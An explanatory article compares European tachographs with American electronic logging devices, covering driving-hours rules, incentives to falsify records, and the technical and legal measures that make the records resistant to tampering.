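# Tamper-resistant recording devices in commercial vehicles: European tachographs and American electronic logging devices

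## Why must trucks carry a recording device?

Most long-distance trucks and coaches in Europe and the United States carry a device that records when the driver was driving. The European device is the tachograph, which records speed and distance as well as driving time and rest. The American one is the electronic logging device, or ELD, which takes driving time from engine data. Both exist mainly so that officials can enforce driving-hours rules, which limit how long a commercial driver may drive and work before resting. The European Commission (2011) counted some 6 million drivers and 900,000 transport firms using tachographs. In *Electronic Logging Devices to be Required Across Commercial Truck and Bus Industries* (2015), the U.S. Department of Transportation expected the ELD requirement to affect about 3 million drivers. The American agency in charge is the Federal Motor Carrier Safety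 Administration (FMCSA).

These mandates interest AI hardware researchers, some of whom want the chips that train AI systems to keep a usage log that an outside inspector can read. Truck recorders have kept such logs for decades, on trucks owned by the firms the logs may incriminate.

### Tired drivers and the limits on hours

The American rules are meant "to keep fatigued drivers off the public roadways", according to FMCSA's *Interstate Truck Driver's Guide to Hours of Service* (2015). Estimates of how many crashes tired drivers cause vary. *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, a study by the computer scientist Ross Anderson that the British transport department funded in 1997–98, cites the estimates of the time. According to one study, sleeping drivers caused about 16% of all crashes on UK roads and 23% of those on motorways. Another source gave a range of 10% to 30%. Alcohol was a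 significant factor in about 3% of crashes. Investigators have no breath test for sleepiness and must infer it afterwards, which probably explains some of the variation.

Those shares cover vehicles of every kind. Heavy commercial vehicles were involved in 6% of serious accidents but 16% of fatal ones, and sleep-related accidents involving them killed about 50 people a year in Britain. Anderson thought draconian enforcement of driving hours might prevent half of those deaths and a breakdown in control might double them. He offered these as order-of-magnitude figures, and they are now old.

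The National Academies' *Hours-of-Service Regulations* (2016) traces American limits back to 1938, when the first version allowed 12 hours of driving and 15 on duty. For four decades from 1962, a driver could drive for 10 hours, rest for eight and start again. Drivers who used the whole allowance were on an 18-hour cycle, so each shift began six hours earlier by the clock than the last. FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers; Driver Rest and Sleep for Safe Operations* (2003) lengthened the rest to 10 hours to give drivers a better chance to sleep, but also raised the driving limit to 11 hours.

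The European limits are also meant to even out competition, because a haulier whose drivers skip their rest can undercut one whose drivers take it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006) gives this as a purpose alongside improving safety and working conditions. It applies to goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes and to vehicles built to carry more than nine people, including the driver.

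The table compares its main limits with those for American truck drivers in Part 395 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), as condensed in FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*. The limits for American bus drivers are slightly different.

| | European Union | United States (trucks) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in a day | 9 hours; 10 hours twice a week | 11 hours, after 10 consecutive hours off duty |
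| Length of the working day | No fixed window, but a new daily rest must fit within 24 hours of the end of the last one | No driving beyond the 14th consecutive hour after coming on duty |
| Break | 45 minutes after 4.5 hours of driving | 30 minutes after 8 hours of driving |
| Daily rest | 11 hours; 9 hours up to three times between weekly rests | 10 hours, which a driver with a sleeper berth may split |
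| Longer periods | 56 hours of driving in a week, 90 in two weeks | No driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 in 8 |
| Weekly rest | Normally 45 hours, with shorter rests allowed in some weeks | None required; 34 hours off duty restarts the weekly count |

European and American rules even define a break differently. In Europe, drivers must do no work during a break, but American drivers can spend theirs unloading because any 30 minutes without driving counts. FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) made the American break due after eight hours of driving instead of eight hours on duty.

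Suppose a driver has rested properly, has plenty of weekly hours left, and sets off at 06:00. The driver stays at the wheel until 14:00, stops for 30 minutes, then drives from 14:30 to 17:30. In the United States, these 11 hours of driving over 11.5 hours are legal. In the EU, the driver is in breach from 10:30, after four and a half hours without a break. The driver reaches the ordinary nine-hour daily limit at 15:30 and the ten-hour limit, which the law allows on two days a week, at 16:30, so the last hour would be illegal on any day.

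The American rules are stricter in some ways, though. A European driver who starts at 06:00, loses hours waiting at loading docks and parks at 21:00 can legally set off again at 06:00 by using one of the three short rests. An American driver with the same schedule would have to stop driving at 20:00 and, if they parked at 21:00 anyway, could not drive again until 07:00.

### Why a limit needs a record

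A roadside inspector can measure a truck's speed with a radar gun but needs a record to check its driver's hours, because the limits apply to totals over a day or a fortnight. The European Parliament and Council reasoned in 2006 that nobody could enforce the two-week limit unless roadside checks covered the whole two weeks. They wanted officers to be able to check the current day and the 28 days before it. Since 31 December 2024 the period has been 56 days, according to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants' *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014*, a guide for inspectors.

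Only the driver and, less directly, the employer can observe all of a driver's hours, and both may want the record to be wrong. Anderson's *Monitoring and Metering* (2020), a chapter of a security engineering textbook, compares the tachograph with the taxi meter. A taxi driver may want the meter to show more miles than the cab covered, while a truck driver usually wants the tachograph to miss some. The pressure to break the rules often comes from employers. In a union poll that Anderson cited in the 1990s, 40% of employed drivers said their employer had asked them in the previous month to exceed their hours.

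Before digital devices, Europe had a different and stronger method than America for dealing with this problem. It used a disc of waxed paper inside the speedometer unit. A turntable rotated the disc once every 24 hours while fine styluses scratched traces of speed, distance and type of activity into the wax. Under a microscope, an examiner could read the speed to the nearest second. Before setting off, the driver wrote a name, starting place, vehicle number, date and odometer reading in the centre of the disc. In the 1990s, drivers had to carry the charts for the current week and for the last driving day of the week before, and employers stored older ones for a year.

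The truck's movement drew the traces, but only handwriting linked them to a particular person. A driver could leave the date blank, or put in a fresh chart and hide the old one. Ghosting, which makes the records show more drivers than there really were, required no tampering with the instrument.

American drivers filled in paper logbooks by hand, without any sensor data, marking each stretch of the 24 hours as driving, on duty but not driving, off duty, or in the sleeper berth. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement, Anthony Foxx, then Secretary of Transportation, called these pencil-and-paper logs "virtually impossible to verify". That slightly overstates the problem, since an inspector could compare a log with toll receipts, fuel bills and delivery papers if the carrier had kept the right ones. FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents*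 (2015), the rule that introduced the ELD, still requires carriers to keep up to eight such documents per driver per day. The device detects driving automatically but depends largely on the driver's entries for the rest of the day.

### Who gains from an honest record

For the driver, an accurate record can mean less pay and a later arrival home. EU law forbids carriers, the firms that operate the trucks, to pay drivers by distance or by load where this would encourage them to break the limits. But the record can also protect drivers, because a dispatcher who demands three more hours at the wheel has a harder time hiding it. FMCSA argued in 2015 that a tamper-resistant device would leave an electronic trail whenever a carrier forced a violation.

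Even so, many drivers saw the device as their employer's tool. FMCSA had issued a narrower rule in 2010 that would have required recorders only for carriers whose records showed violation rates of 10% or more. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, a truckers' group, sued, and in August 2011 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because the agency had not dealt with the risk that carriers would use recorders to harass drivers.

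Carriers have reasons both to exceed the limits on hours and to keep to them. Longer hours get more work out of each truck and each wage, and a carrier that keeps to the limits loses business to one that does not. But EU law makes carriers liable in principle for their drivers' breaches, even those committed abroad. Carriers also have their own uses for accurate data. In the 1990s Anderson found operators using tachograph charts to catch drivers stealing fuel, a loss that could reach 5,000 ECU per vehicle per year (the ECU was the forerunner of the euro). ELDs also save clerical work. FMCSA put the yearly benefits of its 2015 rule at about $3 billion, roughly four-fifths from saved paperwork and the rest from fewer crashes. A carrier can therefore reasonably want accurate data on fuel while preferring that its drivers' rest be recorded less precisely.

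Device vendors owe much of their market to the mandate, and they may face little competition. When Anderson wrote, two firms, VDO Kienzle of Germany and TVI of Britain, shared almost all of a European equipment market worth about 100 million ECU a year. Vendors sell to carriers, not inspectors, and a carrier that means to cheat will prefer a device that makes cheating easy. The vendor does not pay for the crashes. A dishonest vendor does risk losing permission to sell, so its incentive to be honest depends heavily on who grants that permission and on what evidence.

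Among those who handle the records, only inspectors have no obvious reason to want them false. But inspectors are short of time, and some governments care less than others about enforcement. In the 1990s, the EU's target was to check 1% of charts, and some member states ignored it. Other road users gain most from honest records, but they don't keep or check them.

### Five terms

European tachographs need type approval, which means that a public authority tests and approves each model before anyone may sell it. The United States uses self-certification for ELDs. The vendor declares that its device meets the rules, and FMCSA accepts the declaration without independent testing beforehand. FMCSA publishes a test procedure, but vendors may use any other they think suitable before they register.

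A tamper-resistant device is hard to alter, while a tamper-evident device shows when it has been altered. The U.S. Code (2017) requires an ELD to be tamper-resistant, which American law takes to cover both giving the device a false time or place and changing the record afterwards. A device can be tamper-evident without being tamper-resistant. A lead seal on a cable, for example, is very easy to cut, but the cut shows. Paper charts also revealed some tampering. Anderson notes that when a driver interrupted the power, the speed trace could jump from zero to over 100 km/h, which no truck can do. ELDs similarly keep the original entry alongside any correction a driver makes.

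An out-of-service order is an inspector's ban on a driver or vehicle continuing until the violation is corrected. The nearest European equivalent is immobilisation. EU countries must give their officers the power to hold a vehicle when a breach clearly endangers road safety. The countries may also compel the driver to take a daily rest on the spot.

### The main laws by date

In Europe:

- 20 July 1970: the Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC) No 1463/70* (1970) introduces recording equipment in road transport.
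- 20 December 1985: the Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 3821/85* (1985) sets new rules for the paper-chart tachograph, which apply to new vehicles from 1986.
- 15 March 2006: Regulation 561/2006 sets the driving limits described above. From 1 May, new vehicles need a digital tachograph, which stores its record electronically and on smartcards.
- 4 February 2014: Regulation 165/2014 replaces the 1985 law. Its aims, according to the European Parliament's *Tachographs in road transport* (2014), are to make fraud harder and to cut paperwork.
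- 15 June 2019: new vehicles need a smart tachograph, which adds satellite positioning and a short-range radio link. Version 2 follows on 21 August 2023.

In the United States:

- 6 July 2012: a transport statute known as MAP-21 orders the government to require ELDs.
- 16 December 2015: FMCSA publishes the ELD rule.
- 18 December 2017: the ELD requirement takes effect. Carriers that already use an older type of automatic recorder may keep it for two more years.
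- 16 December 2019: the transition ends. From then on, as FMCSA's timetable puts it, all drivers and carriers subject to the rule must use self-certified ELDs from the agency's register.

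## How does a European tachograph protect its record?

A European tachograph has two main parts, joined by a cable. The motion sensor on the gearbox detects the vehicle's movement, and the vehicle unit in the cab records it. The unit is about as big as a car radio, according to the Norwegian Public Roads Administration's *Digital tachographs*. It contains a clock, a memory, a small printer and two card slots, one for the driver and one for a co-driver. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) sets out several hundred numbered requirements for smart tachographs. Older digital tachographs work in much the same way but have no satellite receiver.

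### One journey, from pulse to file

Suppose a truck leaves a Dutch depot for Belgium at 06:00. Before setting off, the driver pushes a personal smartcard, the driver card, into the tachograph's first slot, which locks it in place. The unit checks that the card is genuine and in date, and shows when the driver last removed it. The driver can then enter the hours since then as work, rest or "availability" (roughly, waiting on call), but the unit does not accept driving as a manual entry.

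When the truck pulls away, the gearbox shaft turns and the motion sensor sends pulses. Once the unit has received more than one pulse a second for five seconds, it treats the truck as moving and switches the driver's activity to driving. On a truck that produces 8,000 pulses per kilometre, one pulse a second corresponds to less than half a kilometre an hour, so creeping forward in a queue counts as driving.

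When the truck stops, the unit switches to recording work. To record rest instead, the driver must select it. If the driver does so within two minutes, the unit backdates the rest to the moment the truck stopped. The tachograph therefore measures driving but relies on the driver for everything else. If a driver selects rest and then unloads pallets for 45 minutes, the record shows a 45-minute break, even though European law does not recognise it as one.

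The unit stores each change of activity to the minute. A minute counts as driving if the minutes immediately before and after it are both recorded as driving. Any other minute is recorded as the longest continuous activity within it. The memory must hold at least 365 days of these entries before new data replace the oldest. It also holds the truck's speed for every second of the last 24 hours of movement, which is less than three days' work at nine hours of driving a day.

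The driver card carries its own copy of the driver's activities from truck to truck, so destroying the card does not destroy the unit's record of the driving. The two copies differ only in that the card stores what the driver entered by hand, while the unit stores just a flag showing that the driver entered something.

The vehicle unit releases the driver's card only when the truck has stopped and the unit has finished writing to the card. If someone removes the card early, the unit logs the unfinished session the next time the driver inserts it. The carrier later downloads the data from both the unit and the card. The downloaded files include a digital signature, and the originals are not deleted.

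### How a wrong constant falsifies speed and distance

To convert pulses into kilometres, the unit needs to know how many pulses make one kilometre. A workshop measures how many the vehicle really produces, a figure the regulation calls *w*. It then sets a constant, *k*, which is the number of pulses the unit counts as one kilometre. The two should match. The unit's arithmetic is simple:

- distance = pulses ÷ *k*
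- speed = pulses per hour ÷ *k*

If *w* and *k* are both 8,000 and the truck sends 640,000 pulses between 06:00 and 07:00, the unit records 640,000 ÷ 8,000 = 80 km, at an average of 80 km/h. If the workshop had set *k* to 10,000 instead, the unit would record the same trip as 64 km at an average of 64 km/h. The error multiplies both distance and speed by *w*/*k*, which here is 0.8.

A false constant does not change the recorded driving time, because the unit detects movement from the pulses before converting them into kilometres. It still helps a driver who is short of hours, because it hides speeding. A truck driven at 100 km/h covers 400 km in four hours, but the record shows 320 km at 80 km/h. A driver who kept to 80 km/h would need five hours for the same trip, plus a 45-minute break on the way.

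The tachograph also controls the truck's speed limiter, so a false constant raises the speed at which the limiter engages. In *Monitoring and Metering*, Anderson calls this link a design error. Drivers who only want to go faster have to defeat the tachograph too, so more people have a reason to attack it.

Tyre wear causes some error without any tampering. A tyre with a circumference of 3.15 m loses about 63 mm of it, or 2%, when the tread wears down by 10 mm. The shaft then turns more often per kilometre, so the tachograph reads slightly high. The European Commission allows the measured distance to be off by up to 2% when a workshop installs or inspects the device and up to 4% in use. The false constant above is far outside those limits, but a driver could understate distance by 3% and stay within the limit for a tachograph in use.

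Only someone with a workshop card can calibrate a tachograph. For each of the 20 most recent calibrations, the unit stores the workshop's name, the card number, the constants, the tyre size and the old and new odometer readings. A jump in *k* from 8,000 to 10,000 with no change of tyres would look odd to anyone who read the log.

### The encrypted link and sensor pairing

Some of the older paper-chart tachographs received unencrypted electrical pulses from the sensor through a cable, and a device spliced into the cable could discard some of them on command. In the late 1990s, the EU responded by requiring digital tachographs to encrypt the signal between sensor and unit. Without the key, a device in the cable cannot forge messages that the unit will accept. It can still block the genuine ones, but then the unit logs a "motion data error". The unit also logs any power interruption longer than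 200 milliseconds, except the dip when the engine starts.

Encryption complicates repairs, because the sensor and the unit must share a secret key and garages must be able to replace either part. Anderson considered a telephone hotline that would give garages the keys, but expected people to abuse it, because fitters had a long history of conspiring with drivers and garage staff had misused similar helplines to get unlocking data for stolen cars.

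He describes a solution known as trust on first use, or the resurrecting duckling, after the way a newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees. A new vehicle unit accepts a secret key from the first motion sensor that sends it one. From then on, it accepts data only from that sensor. If the sensor fails, a mechanic uses a workshop card to erase the key, and the unit can then pair with a new sensor as if it were new.

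Pairing stops a driver from plugging in a second sensor that reports whatever the driver likes. A dishonest workshop can still pair one, but this leaves a trace. The unit must store the date of each of its 20 most recent pairings, along with the sensor's serial and approval numbers, and the sensor stores its own first and last pairing. However, if a workshop re-pairs a unit three times in one day, the unit need only keep the first and last of those pairings. Anderson also found that one model used the same error code for a new sensor key as for a power cut, so a dishonest workshop could blame the code on a power cut.

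### Seals and workshop inspections

Encryption begins inside the sensor, so it cannot show whether the sensor is still reading the gearbox. If someone unscrews the sensor, it sends valid, encrypted data showing that the truck is standing still. Smart tachographs check for this by comparing the sensor's data with satellite data, but the older defence is a seal.

According to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants, workshops must seal the tachograph's components and any connection that could be tampered with, including the joint between the sensor and the gearbox. Since March 2022, workshops have had to use independently certified seals on smart tachographs. Each seal has a number, and the vehicle unit stores the numbers of all the seals in place at each calibration. To hide a broken seal, someone would therefore need a replacement with the same number as well as the same appearance.

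A seal works only if the fitter installs it properly. On older tachographs, according to Anderson, some fitters took bribes to wrap the sealing wire anticlockwise, so that it loosened instead of breaking when the driver unscrewed the sensor. The authorities issued seals to workshops rather than to individual fitters, which made it harder to prosecute the fitter responsible.

Inspectors may break a seal if they suspect manipulation. They must keep their own card in the unit from that moment until the inspection ends, and give a written statement with the number of the broken seal. The statement lets an honest driver explain the broken seal at the next check.

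At a periodic inspection, a workshop checks that the tachograph works, that its settings match the vehicle and that nobody has attached a manipulation device. Workshops replace the seals at least every two years. A false constant or a hidden device could therefore remain in place for up to two years unless roadside inspectors find it, or for longer if the workshop takes part in the fraud.

### Four kinds of card

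The vehicle unit gives different powers to different people according to the card they insert. Public authorities in each country issue all four kinds.

| Card | Who holds it | What it does | What the system assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver card | One driver | Identifies the driver and stores the driver's activities | Each driver has one card and uses no one else's |
| Workshop card | Staff of approved workshops, fitters and manufacturers | Activates, tests and calibrates tachographs | The workshop is honest |
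| Company card | The carrier | Displays, prints and downloads the carrier's own data | The carrier keeps the files it downloads |
| Control card | Inspectors and police | Reads the unit and drivers' cards, and checks calibration at the roadside | The officer uses it only for inspections |

The driver card replaces the handwriting on a paper chart. If the truck moves without a suitable card in the slot, the unit logs the drive as an event, with its start and end times. But the unit does not check that the person driving is the one named on the card, so a driver with a borrowed card, or a second one from another country, can appear to be two people.

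A cancelled card can still work for a time. When a driver reports a card lost, the authority issues a replacement with a higher index number. A vehicle unit rejects the old card only if someone has already inserted the new one in that unit. In any other truck, the old card works until it expires. The European Commission notes the risk that two valid cards may coexist in its definition of a replacement card.

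The workshop card is the most powerful of the four cards. While it is in the slot, the unit does not raise its usual alarms for power cuts, bad sensor data or security breaches, because a mechanic may need to disconnect parts. In Anderson's example, someone uses a workshop card to set the clock back from 10 July to 8 July, and the entries for 9 and 10 July then become unreadable.

The Commission's current rules rely more on recording clock adjustments than on preventing them. The unit must store the most recent adjustment and the five largest, each with the old and new times and the number of the workshop card. It also keeps a record of each workshop card's insertion and removal for at least a year. The first version of the smart tachograph also compares its clock with satellite time. If they differ by more than a minute, it logs the conflict and corrects the clock.

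Recording a workshop's name in the log deters only workshops that fear being identified. Britain requires mechanics to pass a criminal records check before they get a card, but Anderson doubts that this is enough. The courts often convict the company, and its owners then set up a new one behind nominee directors. Workshop cards expire after a year, compared with five years for driver cards, so authorities have frequent chances to refuse a new one.

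### Signatures and certificates

A downloaded file is stored on a computer that the carrier controls, so a digital signature shows whether anyone has changed the file since the download. Each vehicle unit and card holds a private key, which stays inside the chip, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The device uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's contents. If the carrier changes one minute of driving to rest, the signature no longer matches, and anyone with the public key can detect the change.

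An inspector also needs to know that the public key belongs to a genuine tachograph or card. Europe uses a chain of certificates to establish this, each a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. The Commission's Joint Research Centre looks after the European root key at the top of the chain. The root authority certifies the keys of an authority in each country, which then certifies the keys in vehicle units and cards.

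When a Spanish inspector checks a file from a Polish driver's card, the inspector's software first uses the European root key to check the Polish authority's certificate. It then uses the Polish authority's key to check the card's certificate, and the card's key to check the file. The Spanish authorities don't need a list of Polish drivers. In the same way, a vehicle unit in any country can check a card from any other country without going online.

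The chain protects against home-made cards and edited files, but it relies on the authorities to keep their private keys secret and check who is applying for a card. A thief who stole a national authority's key could make cards that tachographs all over Europe would accept. If an official issued a card on false papers, it would pass every check, because its certificate would be genuine. A signature also doesn't show that the data were correct when they were signed. If the unit records 64 km for an 80 km journey, it will still sign the record.

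Digital signatures were less useful in court than engineers had hoped. According to Anderson, digital tachographs were the first system to bring them into court in large numbers. Judges saw them as strings of letters and digits on small printed tickets, and had no approved apparatus for checking them. The police instead relied on ordinary procedures for securing evidence. When they raided a trucking company, they copied the computer's disk onto DVDs, sealed the copies in evidence bags, gave one to the defence and kept one for any appeal.

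### Satellite positions

The sensor can show that a truck has moved but not where it was. On older devices, the driver supplies the location. Anderson describes drivers who wrote down a starting village with a very common name, such as Milton in England, so that if an inspector questioned the distance, they could claim to have started from a nearer village with the same name.

A smart tachograph uses satellite navigation to record the vehicle's position when the driver's working period starts and ends, and each time the vehicle's accumulated driving time reaches a multiple of three hours. The position is precise to a tenth of a minute of latitude and longitude, or about 185 metres from north to south.

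The three-hour count tracks the vehicle's driving time, not the driver's. It starts when a workshop activates the tachograph and runs for the life of the unit. If the Dutch truck had already driven two hours and twenty minutes since its last multiple of three hours, the tachograph would record a position 40 minutes after the truck left the depot. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/502* (2018) introduced this count to provide a measure that nobody could reset. Swapping drivers, taking a break or entering a ferry crossing in the unit does not affect it.

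Version 2 also records border crossings. When the truck enters Belgium at 07:00, the unit stores the country it left, the country it entered, the position, the time and the odometer reading, and writes the crossing to the driver card. Drivers with version 1 must stop at the nearest possible place after the border and enter the country by hand. The Commission confirmed that drivers with version 2 do not have to do this, in guidance reported by the trade news site trans.info. Version 2 also records a position when goods are loaded or unloaded, but only if the driver records the operation on the unit.

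These positions can be used to check calibration. If the depot is 80 km from the border by road and the odometer shows 64 km between them, something is wrong with the odometer. The check works best over long distances, and someone has to compare the figures, since a modest error in *k* could look like a shorter route.

The location record is still sparse. A nine-hour day of driving produces a start point, an end point and three points in between, plus any border crossings and loading stops. At 80 km/h, the truck covers 240 km between three-hour points. The receiver could supply far more, but Anderson notes that privacy law in some countries would make it difficult to require a detailed location history. He adds that in serious cases, such as the dumping of toxic waste, the authorities can demand the driver's mobile phone records instead. The unit also protects privacy in normal use by blanking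 out the name of any driver whose card is not in a slot.

### What OSNMA proves, and what it cannot

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the orbit and clock data each satellite broadcasts and the time each signal takes to arrive. Anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate those signals and make the receiver calculate a false position, an attack called spoofing. Version 2 tachographs counter this with Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), a free feature of Europe's Galileo satellites that became operational on 24 July 2025. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/980*, units built before then mark positions as "assumed as authenticated" until they receive a software update.

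The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) describes the check. In outline, it works like this:

1. The receiver obtains Galileo's public key and uses it to check the signature on a "root key", the starting point for a long chain of further keys.
2. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data with a short tag. Galileo has calculated the tag from the data and a key in the chain that is still secret.
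3. The satellite then broadcasts the key, and the receiver checks that it belongs to the same chain as the root key.
4. The receiver calculates the tag for itself from the data and the key. If the result matches the tag it received, the data came from Galileo and nobody has altered them.

A forger needs the key to calculate a valid tag, but the key becomes public only after the receiver has the data and the tag. This protection works only if the receiver's own clock is roughly right, because otherwise a forger could use an old key and pass off the result as current.

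Galileo uses short tags because it has only 600 bits for authentication every 30 seconds. A receiver must verify at least 40 bits of tag for each set of navigation data, so a random guess would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Only some satellites transmit tags at any moment, but their tags also cover the other satellites' data.

OSNMA does not protect against jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out the satellite signals, because the receiver then has no data to check. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) states that the service prevents neither jamming nor spoofing, but helps receivers identify spoofing. When a smart tachograph has no signal, it stores the last known position and its time. After more than three hours of driving without a signal, it logs an event. Version 2 can also log an anomaly as soon as its receiver detects jamming.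 An inspector can then see that positions are missing, but not where the truck went.

A subtler attack is to pick up genuine Galileo signals in one place and rebroadcast them in another. OSNMA authenticates the data in the signal but not the measurement of how long it took to arrive. Because the rebroadcast data and tags are genuine, they can pass the check, but the receiver calculates the position of the antenna that first picked them up. Another service, now in preparation, will authenticate the timing part of one Galileo signal, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. It uses a different frequency from OSNMA, so a tachograph would need a receiver that can pick up both frequencies.

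Protection against even ordinary spoofing depends heavily on how well the manufacturer has built the receiver. The European Union does not guarantee that a position calculated from authentic data is itself authentic, and the Galileo programme has no plans to certify receivers that use OSNMA. Tachograph receivers are certified through type approval instead.

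## How does an American electronic logging device work?

An American ELD takes its data from the truck's engine computer, and the driver logs in with a username. It has no sealed sensor and uses no card issued by a public authority. FMCSA sets the technical requirements in Appendix A to its ELD rules. They specify what the device must do and leave the design to the vendor, so an ELD can be a unit fixed in the cab or a handheld device that moves from truck to truck.

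### An adapter, an app and a server

A typical product has three parts. An adapter plugs into the truck's diagnostic port and reads data from the engine computer. An app on a phone or tablet shows the driver's log and accepts the driver's entries. The vendor's server stores the logs and displays them to the carrier's office.

Different vendors can sell the same adapter with their own software. CDLLife's *FMCSA revokes five ELDs, carriers have 60 days to replace* lists adapter model PT30 with a product called Green Light ELD, and CDLLife's *FMCSA revokes nine ELDs, gives carriers 60 day deadline for replacement* lists it with another vendor's product. The screen can also vary. One vendor registered a "BYOD" (bring your own device) version of its ELD and a separate version for Garmin hardware, according to CDLLife's *FMCSA knocks four ELDs off list of approved devices*.

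Appendix A makes a vendor's server hard to do without, although it does not require one. When a driver changes trucks within a carrier, the ELD in the new truck must be able to produce that driver's complete record for the current day and the previous seven days. European drivers carry this history on their driver cards, but the obvious way to move it between American trucks is over the internet, through the vendor.

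The record is therefore reliable only if the vendor is honest. An ELD must not let anyone alter or erase the original data, but the vendor writes the software that enforces this rule. Appendix A does not require the adapter to sign its readings, so nobody can later prove what the engine computer reported. An entry that the vendor has changed on the server can look like any other entry.

The carrier creates the drivers' accounts and must check that each licence is valid and belongs to the driver using the account. The ELD must prevent a carrier from creating more than one account for the same licence.

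### What the device records

An ELD must automatically start recording driving once the truck passes a set speed, which can be no higher than 5 mph. A truck that creeps through a queue at 3 mph may never reach that threshold, whereas a tachograph would record driving at that speed.

The driver stops at a warehouse at 10:20. Once the truck has stood still for five minutes, the ELD prompts the driver to confirm that the status is still "driving". If the driver does not respond within a minute, the ELD changes the status to "on duty, not driving". A driver who forgets to press a button is therefore logged as driving for about six minutes too long. As with the tachograph, the driver must select rest by hand.

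The ELD makes an entry when:

- the driver changes duty status, or starts or ends personal use or a yard move
- the truck has been moving for an hour since the last such entry
- someone logs in or out
- the engine starts or stops
- the driver certifies the day's log as true
- the ELD detects a fault in itself or its data, or the fault clears.

A typical entry contains the time, position, distance driven and engine running time, and identifies the driver, truck and carrier. Appendix A does not require a record of speed, although an inspector can calculate an average speed from the miles between hourly entries. The device's clock must stay within 10 minutes of the correct time.

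The ELD rounds positions to a hundredth of a degree, which is about 0.7 miles from north to south. FMCSA puts the overall accuracy at about a mile. The American device records a position roughly once per hour of driving, compared with once every three hours for the European one, but each position is much less precise. Appendix A forbids outside interference with the position but requires no check like OSNMA to detect forged satellite signals.

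The odometer and engine-hour readings help reveal gaps. If the last entry before a shutdown shows 412,000 miles and the next engine start shows 412,180, someone drove 180 miles without the ELD recording it. The ELD must also log a fault within seconds if it cannot get engine data it needs. If it loses the connection for more than 30 minutes in a day, it must declare a malfunction.

The driver must then return to paper logs, and the carrier normally has eight days to repair the device. Unplugging the adapter therefore leaves a trace but also lets the driver use paper temporarily. Drivers must carry enough blank log sheets for eight days. On 22 July 2026, FMCSA's *Rescinding the Requirement for Electronic Logging Device Operator's Manual* (2026) ended the requirement that they also carry the ELD's manual.

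### Edits and annotations

Drivers make mistakes, so the ELD must let them correct their logs. Suppose a driver takes lunch from 12:00 to 12:30 but forgets to select "off duty". The driver can correct the entry that evening but must add a note of at least four characters, including spaces, explaining the change.

When a driver edits an entry, the ELD must keep the original. It marks the original "inactive – changed" and adds a new entry labelled as the driver's edit. The file that an inspector receives includes both. The carrier can only propose changes, which the driver accepts or rejects. Rejected proposals also stay in the file.

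Nobody may edit the hourly entries or the records of logins, engine starts and faults, or shorten automatically recorded driving time. That time can be reassigned in only two cases. A driver can claim driving that the ELD recorded while nobody was logged in. Two drivers who share a truck can also correct a mix-up between them if the ELD lists each as the other's co-driver and both confirm the change.

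These rules protect driving time much better than other working time. A driver who spends two hours unloading can change the entry from "on duty" to "off duty" and use two fewer hours of the weekly limit of 60 or 70 hours. The device keeps the original entry, but the driver made that one too. An inspector can see that the driver changed the entry but needs other evidence, such as a warehouse receipt, to know which version is true.

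Each entry also gets the next number in a single sequence shared by everyone who uses the device. If someone deletes entry 4,107, the sequence jumps from 4,106 to 4,108. But software that deletes an entry can also renumber the rest, so this check, too, relies on the vendor.

### Driving with nobody logged in

If the truck moves when nobody has logged in, the ELD must show a warning and record the driving under an "Unidentified Driver" account. The next driver to log in must either claim the driving or state that someone else did it. The carrier must then assign any unclaimed driving to the right driver or explain why it is unassigned, and must keep the record for six months.

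If this unclaimed driving exceeds 30 minutes in a day, the ELD must warn every driver who logs in that day and for the next seven days. The warning can clear earlier if drivers claim enough of the time. Inspectors can see the warning too, which gives drivers a reason to sort out old entries.

A phone-based ELD can miss a trip if the driver leaves the phone at home, because the adapter left in the truck does not count as an ELD by itself. The vendor can choose to make the adapter save the driving data and report it later as unidentified driving, according to ELD Federal Requirements' *Technical FAQ's*, a copy of answers that FMCSA published in 2017. Otherwise, the main trace of the trip may be a jump in the odometer reading.

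### Personal use and yard moves

Carriers may let drivers use the truck for personal trips. Before setting off, the driver selects "off duty" and marks the trip as personal, and the ELD then does not count it as driving. The ELD must also record positions less precisely, to within a radius of roughly 10 miles instead of 1, and omit the mileage and engine hours from its hourly entries.

The ELD records the odometer reading when the engine starts and stops. If a driver finishes work and drives 40 miles to a motel, an inspector can find the distance by subtracting one reading from the other. But the readings would be the same if the driver had run out of legal driving hours and driven 40 miles closer to the next customer.

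Drivers can also mark moving a truck around a depot as a yard move, which the ELD records as work but not as driving. The ELD clears the mark when the engine is next switched off and on, so a driver who forgets about it does not hide the next day's driving. Personal use continues after a restart only if the driver confirms it. Both options are off until the carrier enables them for a driver. Appendix A sets no maximum speed or distance for either.

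### Check values without a secret

Each change of duty status and hourly entry carries a two-character check value. FMCSA describes its purpose as finding entries that someone may have "inappropriately modified" after the original recording. The ELD calculates it with a published formula that contains no secret:

1. Convert each character in ten fields, including the time, position and username, to a number from a published table, and add the numbers up.
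2. Divide the total by 256 and keep the remainder.
3. Write the remainder as eight binary digits and rotate them three places to the left.
4. Flip the first two and last two digits, and write the result in hexadecimal.

Suppose the total is 300. The remainder is 44, or 00101100 in binary. Rotation gives 01100001, and flipping the four digits gives 10100010, which is A2 in hexadecimal.

If a transmission error changes one digit of the time, the total changes and A2 no longer matches. Random damage to several characters would escape detection about one time in 256. The formula also doesn't depend on the order of characters, so changing an entry's time from 14:30 to 13:40, which has the same digits, leaves the check value unchanged.

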